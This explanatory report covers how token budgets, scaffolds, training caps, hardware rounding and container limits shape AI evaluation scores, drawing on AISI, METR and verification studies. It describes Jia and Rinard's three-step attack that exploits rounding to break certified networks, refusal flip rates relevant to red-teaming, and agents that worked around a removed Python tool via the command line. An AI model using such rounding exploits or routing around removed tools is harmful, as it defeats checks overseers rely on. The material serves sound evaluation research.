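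Part of the pattern follows from how evaluators count successes. McFadyen and colleagues draw the whole curve from one set of long attempts and credit each success at the number of tokens where it first occurred. A score counted this way cannot fall as the budget grows, so only the size of the rise is informative. As with cactus plots, the method may also understate scores at small budgets, because an agent told it had only 2.5 million tokens might explore less and finish sooner.

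The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the finding that the increase was large. Fourteen hours is longer than any task in the set that AISI described before the July estimates. That set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI also used a *penalised* fit, which keeps the curve from becoming extreme when a model solves nearly every task. This gives an estimate where an ordinary fit might not, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

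### How the budget compares with other choices

METR's horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, have had a similar problem with penalties. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in this part of its calculation lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. It noted that its results become more sensitive to such choices as models solve more of its tasks.

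In January 2026, METR (2026) also changed its tasks, enlarging the set from 170 to 228 and more than doubling the number that take a person at least eight hours. It moved to different evaluation software at the same time. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributed most of the changes to the tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software. METR knows least about the difficulty of the longest tasks, because it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

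Uncertainty about human times also affects the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much. The next table compares these effects with that of the token budget.

| Change in method | Tasks | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the token limit from 2.5 to 50 million | AISI, cyber | About 7 times as long for the best models | About 38% shorter |
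| A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people | METR, mostly software | Up to 2.3 times as long or as short | Less than 10% |
| The new task set and evaluation software | METR, mostly software | From 57% shorter to 55% longer | About 20% shorter, for models since 2023 |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | METR, mostly software | 28% to 47% longer | Less than 10% |
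| Correcting the calculation | METR, mostly software | Up to 20% shorter for recent models | – |

The token budget has the largest effect in the table, on both the horizon and the trend. The comparison is loose because the budget result comes from AISI's cyber tasks, while the other results come from METR's tasks. METR's horizons may depend less on tokens. AISI notes that, judging by METR's results, scores may not keep rising at high budgets on all software tasks.

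After each evaluation, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. This check can prevent the worst underestimates, but METR's description of its method doesn't include the token limit, so readers can't compare METR's horizons with AISI's at the same budget.

Equal ratios between horizons can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, the rise AISI measured, from 40 minutes to 4 hours, is in the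 range where longer horizons are hard to gain.

### Longer and less checkable tasks

METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents its latest evaluation, which covers skills that could speed up AI research and development. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, writes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities continue to improve exponentially while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement.

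Before this update, METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Adding long tasks addresses that problem but makes the token limit matter more. If AISI's power law holds, a task five times as long needs three to five times as many tokens. A limit that was more than high enough for the old tasks could cut off many attempts at the new ones.

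The new evaluation also includes tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first is a null result, so its strength depends on how many designs the models produced and how long they could work on each. But extra tokens may help less here than in hacking, because a model that can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one could spend many more tokens revising a design without improving it.

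### Biology and chemistry

There is much less evidence on how budgets affect scores for biological and chemical risks. AISI's March study covers only cyber tasks, and AISI says more testing is needed to find out whether the results hold elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues used seven benchmarks, none of which measures whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The closest are a set of medical questions, on which larger budgets raised scores by almost nothing, and a set of expert-level academic questions, on which they raised scores by about 12 percentage points.

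AISI's explanation for the differences between subjects is that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes code to exploit a security flaw can run the code and see whether it works. An agent that plans a laboratory experiment can't find out on a computer alone whether the experiment would succeed, so extra tokens may improve its plan only a little. Tasks such as analysing genetic data with software give more feedback, so they might respond to extra tokens more like the cyber tasks do.

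If a model fails a biology evaluation at a single budget, its developer would have to run that evaluation at several budgets to find out how much a larger one would raise the score. The developer can't estimate this from the cyber results. The medical results don't justify treating the score as final, since answering a doctor's questions is a different task from planning an experiment.

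## How can an evaluator tell a budget limit from a capability limit?

An agent that runs out of tokens scores zero whether it was one step from success or had been repeating the same mistake for hours. The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to raise the budget and see whether the score rises. McFadyen and colleagues did this on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, alongside the hacking tests described earlier.

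### Raising the budget on five benchmarks

The study covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, and FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions, and HealthBench contains medical questions.

Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. After submitting an answer, it could revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In five of the ten attempts, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it learned only that the answer had been received.

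The table compares scores at the study's limits with scores at the largest budget that published evaluations typically allow. The last column adjusts for the size of the budget increase, assuming scores rise with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
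| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench score rose by only about one point, but its token budget rose by 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. HealthBench's budget rose more than 600-fold with almost no effect on the score, which is much stronger evidence that the token budget was not limiting the score.

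At lower budgets, extra tokens do improve performance on the two software benchmarks. AISI reports a gain of about 25% from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Published evaluations of these benchmarks can already have budgets that cover most of the tokens that help.

### When does a curve count as flat?

McFadyen and colleagues used a simple test for a *plateau*, the part of a curve where more budget brings almost no further gain. If *y*(*C*) is the score in per cent at a budget of *C* tokens, the growth at the limit is

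*g* = [*y*(*C*) − *y*(*C*/2)] / log<sub>10</sub>(2)

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing by log<sub>10</sub>(2), which is about 0.301, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. The researchers call growth weak if *g* is below 1 point.

Suppose a model scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 61.2% with 10 million. Then *g* = 1.2 / 0.301 ≈ 4.0, so the curve is still rising. If the second score were 60.2%, *g* would be about 0.7 and the curve would count as flat. The dividing line is a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling.

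That difference is very small. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes are enough to cross the threshold. The FrontierMath set has 12 tasks, so a single late success among 60 attempts adds 1.7 points and gives a *g* of 5.5. One lucky attempt can therefore change the result from a plateau to a rising curve. The researchers describe the threshold as a convention.

By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had levelled off on HealthBench by 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off before the limit.

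A curve can also flatten because the benchmark lacks longer tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) separates two reasons why models use more compute than they used to. They use more on a given task, and they complete larger tasks. If every task in a benchmark takes a person an hour or less, raising the budget can't show whether the model can complete tasks that take a person a day.

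### Why did the failed attempts stop?

Evaluators can also look at how each failed attempt ended. In this study, the software stopped an attempt if a separate language model judged that at least three submissions in a row were essentially the same. The table covers the attempts with feedback, which ended as soon as the model submitted a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repeating an answer | Ran out of tokens | Share of failures that ran out of tokens |
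|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 39% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 1% |
| HealthBench | – | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

No HealthBench attempt earned full marks, so none counts as solved. On TerminalBench, the rising curve and the many attempts that ran out of tokens suggest a budget limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, 99% of failures ended in repeated answers, so a higher token limit alone would have prevented very few of them.

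These records also change how to read HealthBench's flat curve. Without feedback, no attempt used all of its 10 million tokens. The models stopped producing new answers long before that, so nobody has seen what they would do if they kept working through the whole budget. The rule against repetition is also a limit, since a model might have tried something new on its next submission.

Scores also depend on the number of submissions allowed. Average scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 14 on HealthBench and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam between the first submission and the best one. An evaluator who allows only one submission can therefore miss abilities that a larger token budget would not reveal. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without, so some of what looks like inability is a lack of information about which answers were wrong.

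### Running out of tokens without needing more

An attempt that runs out of tokens may have failed for reasons other than the budget, as a joint exercise by government testing bodies from Singapore, the UK, Japan and other countries shows. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. In the cybersecurity part, two unnamed models, E and F, attempted hacking tasks from the public benchmarks Cybench and Intercode.

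Model E hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, twice the share on TerminalBench. Yet doubling the limit to 5 million barely changed its success rate of around 10%. Both models had reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

The transcripts suggest that Model E spent some of its remaining budget repeating itself. In 55% of its attempts, it wrote nearly the same reasoning in consecutive steps, and in 29% it made the same tool call at least three times in a row. In one case it wrote that it was giving up, then wrote the same thing again on its next turn. Model F seldom got stuck in its reasoning (4% of attempts) and usually gave up through a tool provided for that purpose. Only 19% of Model F's failed Cybench tasks reached the limit, but this doesn't show that it is more capable, because Model E solved slightly more of the tasks on average.

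To learn more about such censored runs, evaluators can check whether the agent was still making progress, such as gaining access to new files, or resume some of the runs with a larger budget. Seah and colleagues tested only doubling the budget, on two models. In AISI's later cyber tests, newer models still benefited from budgets well beyond 10 million tokens.

Some failures came from neither a budget limit nor a capability limit. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts flagged internet-access problems in almost all of about 40 hard tasks. If a task needs a connection that the test environment doesn't provide, a larger budget or a better model may not be enough to solve it.

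### One long attempt or ten short ones

Evaluators can also keep the total budget fixed and divide it differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The table gives average scores at each benchmark's full limit and the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

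| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Below these budgets, splitting hurts, as it would in the network attack described earlier. With a total of 10 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, ten attempts of 1 million each do worse than a single attempt. Even at the full limit, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved fewer FrontierMath tasks with ten short attempts than with one long one. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting.

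The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably overstated. A language model grades the answers, and on a sample where two stronger models agreed closely, its score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was more than 0.2 too high for 17% of submissions and more than 0.2 too low for 18%. The measure counts a task as solved if any attempt passes, so these errors don't cancel out as they would in an average, contrary to what McFadyen and colleagues argue. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten submissions would score more than 0.2 too high about 84% of the time. The real effect is smaller because errors tend to cluster on the same questions.

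If a long attempt stops improving but fresh attempts with the same total budget succeed, the model could do the task and the long attempt was stuck. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *When Agents Slow Down*. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster, where any improvement counts.

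They compared the agents' progress with the simplest alternative, which is to start afresh many times and keep the best result. Suppose one person makes *n* independent attempts and another makes *m*. The best of all *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first person wins with probability *n* / (*n* + *m*). On the Elo scale, which comes from chess and on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, that is a lead of

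400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*n* / *m*)

Fresh attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in the budget. Several of the four agents gained faster than this at smaller budgets, but at the largest budgets all four gained more slowly, on average across the problems.

On one packing problem, the agent fell below the rate at 38 million tokens. With a total of 100 million tokens, three separate sessions beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Liu and colleagues present three as the number their rule predicted, but 100 divided by 38 is 2.6, which the rule as written rounds down to two.

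In a programming contest that the researchers recreated, two agents leveled off within runs of up to three days. The ten best human contestants kept improving and eventually overtook both, so better solutions were still possible when the agents leveled off.

### When more tokens lower the score

A larger budget can also make results worse. In 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a correct answer on HealthBench and then replace it with a worse one.

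Their main curves can't show this, because they give credit for the best answer at any point in an attempt. For medical advice, or for instructions that nobody can test safely, the first or last answer is closer to what a user would get. Scoring only the first or only the last answer lowered results on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

*TML-Bench* (2026) tested agents on data-science competitions with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. As the limit rose, the median result never got worse in 23 of 40 combinations of model and competition, but it dropped at least once in the other 17. If time made no difference, three results would fall in that order by chance about one time in six, or in about 7 of the 40. Extra time therefore helped overall, but with only five runs per setting, a single drop may be noise. An evaluator who tested just two budgets could easily mistake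 such a drop for a plateau.

### A plateau belongs to a model and its scaffold

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and warn that HealthBench's flat curve may partly reflect that choice. The joint exercise shows how much a scaffold can matter: Seah and colleagues removed the tool that let the agents run Python code directly, but left Python on the machine. Most agents worked around this, for instance by starting Python from the command line. On Intercode, Model E's token use rose about 13-fold and Model F's about 120-fold, while their success rates fell somewhat.

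A budget that is generous when a model has a tool could be far too small for the same model and tasks without it. A better scaffold might also make performance rise with compute where it had been flat. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that how quickly performance improves with compute depends on the model, prompting, tools, procedure and type of task, and has to be measured for each combination.

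A plateau therefore supports the claim that this model, in this scaffold, gains little from more tokens. To claim that the model lacks the ability, an evaluator would also have to try other scaffolds, and could never try them all. This limitation matters most when the people who might misuse the model have more time to build a scaffold than the evaluator had.

### Limits that come from training

Some plateaus come from how developers trained the model. Models learn to reason at length by practising on problems with checkable answers, and developers usually cap the length of each attempt to save money. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes some models that improve with more compute only up to the largest amount they used per task in training, and others that keep improving beyond it, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*.

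A single huge training task would distort this definition, so Tillman sets the reference point *N* such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used at most *N* each. Two numbers then describe a model:

- The *ceiling* is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising.
- The *slope* compares progress above *N* with the trend below it. Suppose a model scores 40% at *N* and the trend predicts 50% at 10*N*. If it actually scores 46%, it has made 6 of the predicted 10 points, and the slope is 0.6.

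*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) contains clear examples of the first kind. The researchers trained small models on mathematics problems with a cap on the length of each attempt, then tested them with larger budgets. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics before and after training with an 8,000-token cap.

| Token budget in the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
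|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After this training | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

Training made the model far better with a budget of 8,000 tokens but far worse with 64,000. Attempts that reached the token cap during training without an answer earned no reward, which probably discouraged long reasoning. Training on easier problems, where attempts seldom reached the cap, preserved more of the model's ability to use extra tokens.

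The researchers took a version trained with a 4,000-token cap, deleted its final answers and made it continue reasoning, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems did not improve, so the trained models had not merely learned to stop early.

The plateau at 56.5% is therefore real, and the test with *g* would correctly find it. But the same model scored 78.8% before the training, so 56.5% is not the limit for a model of this size. If a developer publishes both versions, a safety claim based only on the trained version would miss the stronger one.

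These were small models, and the largest ones may behave differently. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some subjects, and that such extrapolation makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder. Outsiders can seldom check whether a model extrapolates, because they don't know how much compute the companies used per task in training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, so the budget at which one model plateaus is a poor guide to where its successor will level off.

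### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Brown argued for evaluating models by plotting performance against compute. The high-compute end of the curve often matters most for safety, so evaluators would like to predict it from results at lower compute. AISI lists how to do this as an open question and is working on methods. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped changing as the budget rises.

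The results for Qwen3.5-4B show that a simple forecast can be badly wrong. The trained version gained 28 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Another gain of that size would have taken it to 78% at 16,000 tokens, but it levelled off at 56.5%. The untrained version was 41 points behind the trained one at 8,000 tokens but 22 points ahead at 64,000.

Evaluators also can't safely rely on a curve from similar tasks. Liu and colleagues found that a benchmark's average curve did not show where the agent would slow down on the packing problem. They had to measure the curve for that problem up to 100 million tokens, although a forecast was supposed to make such a long run unnecessary.

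Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models and statistical methods could predict an AI research agent's later scores from the first 5% to 20% of its run. None did better than assuming that the score would stay where it was. Agents' best scores rise in steps, with long flat stretches between them, and the language models often predicted gains that did not occur.

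Forecasts were better when they used several runs of the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol was given the first 20% of every run and ranked tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect, and the rankings improved as the number of runs rose from two to eight. Short runs can help an evaluator decide which tasks to give a large budget, but the evaluator still has to complete the long runs before treating a low score as the model's limit.

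## When does hardware change the result and not only the speed?

Better hardware lets a search do more before its time runs out. Hardware can also change the answer, because computers don't all round numbers the same way, and the difference can turn a violation into a non-violation. A test machine that runs short of memory or processor time can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

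### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, a sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart.

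- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the computer rounds it up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

If a network raises an alarm whenever this sum exceeds 1, only the first order sets it off. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give about 1.0043. Extra digits make such differences smaller and rarer but don't remove them. For example, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order can change the last digits of the result even in FP32.

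A neural network adds up long lists of products in every layer. To save time, a processor often splits a long sum into parts and combines them at the end. How it splits the sum depends on the type of processor, the software and the number of inputs it handles at once. Because the processor rounds as it adds, different splits can give slightly different totals, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

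### A counterexample that fails on another machine

These differences are usually far too small to change a network's answer, but they can matter for a counterexample very close to the boundary. Wu (2025) told the competitors on the organisers' behalf, in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that some inputs violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another.

The organisers had not seen this problem in earlier years, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it. The second also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The table shows how many answers each tool got wrong under each rule, including claimed violations without a counterexample.

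| Verifier | Exact check | Tolerance of a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The tolerance changed 433 "proved" answers from correct to wrong, because it allowed another tool's counterexample to count. SobolBox, which doesn't produce real proofs, gave 382 of these answers, and four tools designed to prove properties gave the other 51. The final ranking hardly changed, with NNV and nnenum swapping fifth and sixth place.

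### How a proof and a counterexample can both count as correct

Suppose a property requires a network's margin to stay above zero, and the smallest margin over all the allowed inputs is 0.0000004. One verifier correctly proves that the margin is always positive. Another returns the input with the smallest margin. This input satisfies the property, but it counts as a counterexample under a tolerance of 0.000001 because its margin is below that. If the organisers rule in favour of the counterexample, the first verifier loses 150 points for a correct proof.

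A tolerance on the inputs causes the same problem. If a property allows each pixel to change by up to 0.01, accepting a change of 0.010001 lets in images that the property doesn't cover.

Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The organisers allow no tolerance on the input, and they run the network with fixed versions of the software, on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. They then put each counterexample into one of three classes:

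| What the check shows | Class | Points | Can it prove another tool wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is allowed and the output breaks the property | Correct | 10 | Yes |
| The input is allowed and the output misses by at most 0.0001 | Correct with tolerance | 10 | No |
| Anything else | Incorrect | −150 | No |

In the example above, both verifiers would now earn 10 points. Their results would still contradict each other, but the first verifier would no longer lose points for it. The tolerance is also 100 times larger than in 2025, but this does less harm now that a near miss can't overturn a proof.

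Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes the verdict repeatable within the competition, but running the network on other software may still give a different verdict. The reference hardware can also vary, because the check uses the processor of whichever rented computer the team chose.

### Breaking a network that passed verification

A deployed network runs on whatever hardware and software its owner uses. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a network running on a real computer can violate a property that a verifier has certified. Verifiers typically model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but the real network rounds at every step. The verifier's own calculations usually involve rounding too.

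Their attack on a complete verifier called MIPVerify had three steps:

1. They took an image at which the verifier had proved the network robust, and dimmed it until the proof only just succeeded. Dimming it by another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to a wrong label.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels, stayed within the allowed distance, and kept the changes that moved the network's actual output closer to a wrong label.

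Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs, using five methods of computing the network's convolutional layers. They found violations in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Method of computing the layers | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
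| Graphics card, "implicit GEMM" | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The last three methods ran on the same graphics card. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, gave violations for 25 of the photographs, while another method gave 6. A claim that names the graphics card but not the software therefore omits a factor that can change the result.

The attack's 238 failures are weak evidence of safety, because the attack also had a limited budget. Jia and Rinard attribute the failures partly to the verifier running out of time in the second step.

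*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a violation for an unaltered test image, inside the distance that a verifier had certified as safe, so violations are not limited to near-boundary images made by dimming real ones. Finding them still takes a deliberate search, and ordinary camera noise is unlikely to produce one. They matter mainly when an attacker can choose the input exactly.

Verifiers that use rough bounds have some accidental protection against rounding errors. One of them, CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false proofs for the images closest to the boundary. Jia and Rinard then built a network with specially chosen weights that made CROWN produce a false proof. They also warn against trying to fix the problem by verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because a network can magnify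 rounding errors by any amount.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that verifiers should prove properties of the deployed model, not the full-precision one. A verifier can allow for rounding, but its proof then covers only the implementations whose rounding it allows for. Jia and Rinard ask developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their proofs cover.

### One prompt, 80 answers

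Rounding can have larger effects in language models, because one changed word can alter everything the model writes after it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the software picks among these tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

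In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

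The main cause was the *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together. The batch size affects how the server splits up its sums, and it depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of each sum no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The new calculations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

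Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models at temperature zero under 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviations of one model's results (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) across these settings on two sets of mathematics problems. A standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with slightly more significant digits than BF16.

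| Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 30 problems | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Score on 500 problems | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Length of answers to the 30 problems | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Length of answers to the 500 problems | 2,774 tokens | 2,090 tokens | 139 tokens |

The 9-point figure comes from a set of 30 problems, where it amounts to fewer than three answers. On 500 problems, most of the differences cancel out in the average, but the model's answers still diverged at some point on more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32.

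Hardware can change the result because the two most likely tokens often have almost the same probability. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead and continued from there. Running everything in FP32 would prevent most of these differences, but it doubles the memory and time the model needs.

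Answer length can vary with hardware, so the same model may finish a problem within a token cap on one machine and run out of tokens on another.

Agents have even more chances to diverge, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, and trajectories often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

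### Reproducing a rare violation

Developers usually check a red team's report that a model answered a forbidden request by sending the same prompt again. The report may be correct even if the model then refuses.

Two studies measured how often refusals change. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared repeated runs of the same prompts and found an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run misclassified 7.6% of the prompts. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested only changes in serving conditions, such as batch size, and found a much lower rate. Automatic grading of three small models flagged 63 apparent flips, but a manual check found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which suggests a rate of about 0.16%.

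The two studies are too different to compare directly, but the manual check shows how easily grading mistakes can inflate such rates. The changes also go in both directions. In Kadadekar's larger test of 15 models, a different batch size turned 159 answers into refusals and 81 refusals into answers.

Kadadekar then reran 55 cases in which the grade had changed. On a standard server, only 22 changed again, 15 of them in the same direction as the first time. With calculations that don't depend on the batch size, none changed.

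Suppose a harmful answer appears in 8 of 1,000 requests, as "New York City" did in the Feynman test. A developer who resends the prompt once has a 0.8% chance of seeing it and would need 373 requests for a 95% chance, assuming batch sizes vary as much as they did on the original server. On an otherwise idle machine, every request might run in a batch of one and produce the same refusal, however many times the developer resends the prompt.

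A single input can show that an image classifier fails, though the failure may appear only on certain hardware. For a language model, the prompt alone may not be enough to reproduce a violation. A red team that finds a rare violation should save the full output, along with the model version, number format, type and number of GPUs, software and, if possible, the batch size. The saved output is a record of the violation even if nobody can reproduce it.

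Testing with batch-independent calculations makes results repeatable, but it shows only one of the answers that users of an ordinary server might get. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the same software and batch settings that the deployed model will use.

### A memory limit that ends the attempt

An agent under test also needs a computer to run its commands on. Evaluators usually give each attempt a *container*, a closed-off part of a machine with its own limits on memory and processor time. Two settings control its memory. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount the machine reserves for the container, and the *kill threshold* is the level of memory use at which the machine shuts the container down.

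Suppose a container is guaranteed 2 gigabytes of memory and is killed if it exceeds that amount. If the agent installs a program that briefly needs 2.1 gigabytes, the attempt ends, although the agent did nothing wrong. If the kill threshold is 6 gigabytes instead, the container can borrow spare memory and the agent can continue.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Anthropic's scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the test system. Anthropic had set both limits to the amount the benchmark specifies for each task, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it briefly.

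Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes the experiment that followed. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold under six settings, from strict limits to no limits. The table shows three of them.

| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
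|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the specification, the main effect of the extra resources was to prevent crashes. The score hardly rose, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Anthropic gives a *p*-value of 0.40 for this range, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time. The experiment therefore can't rule out a small gain.

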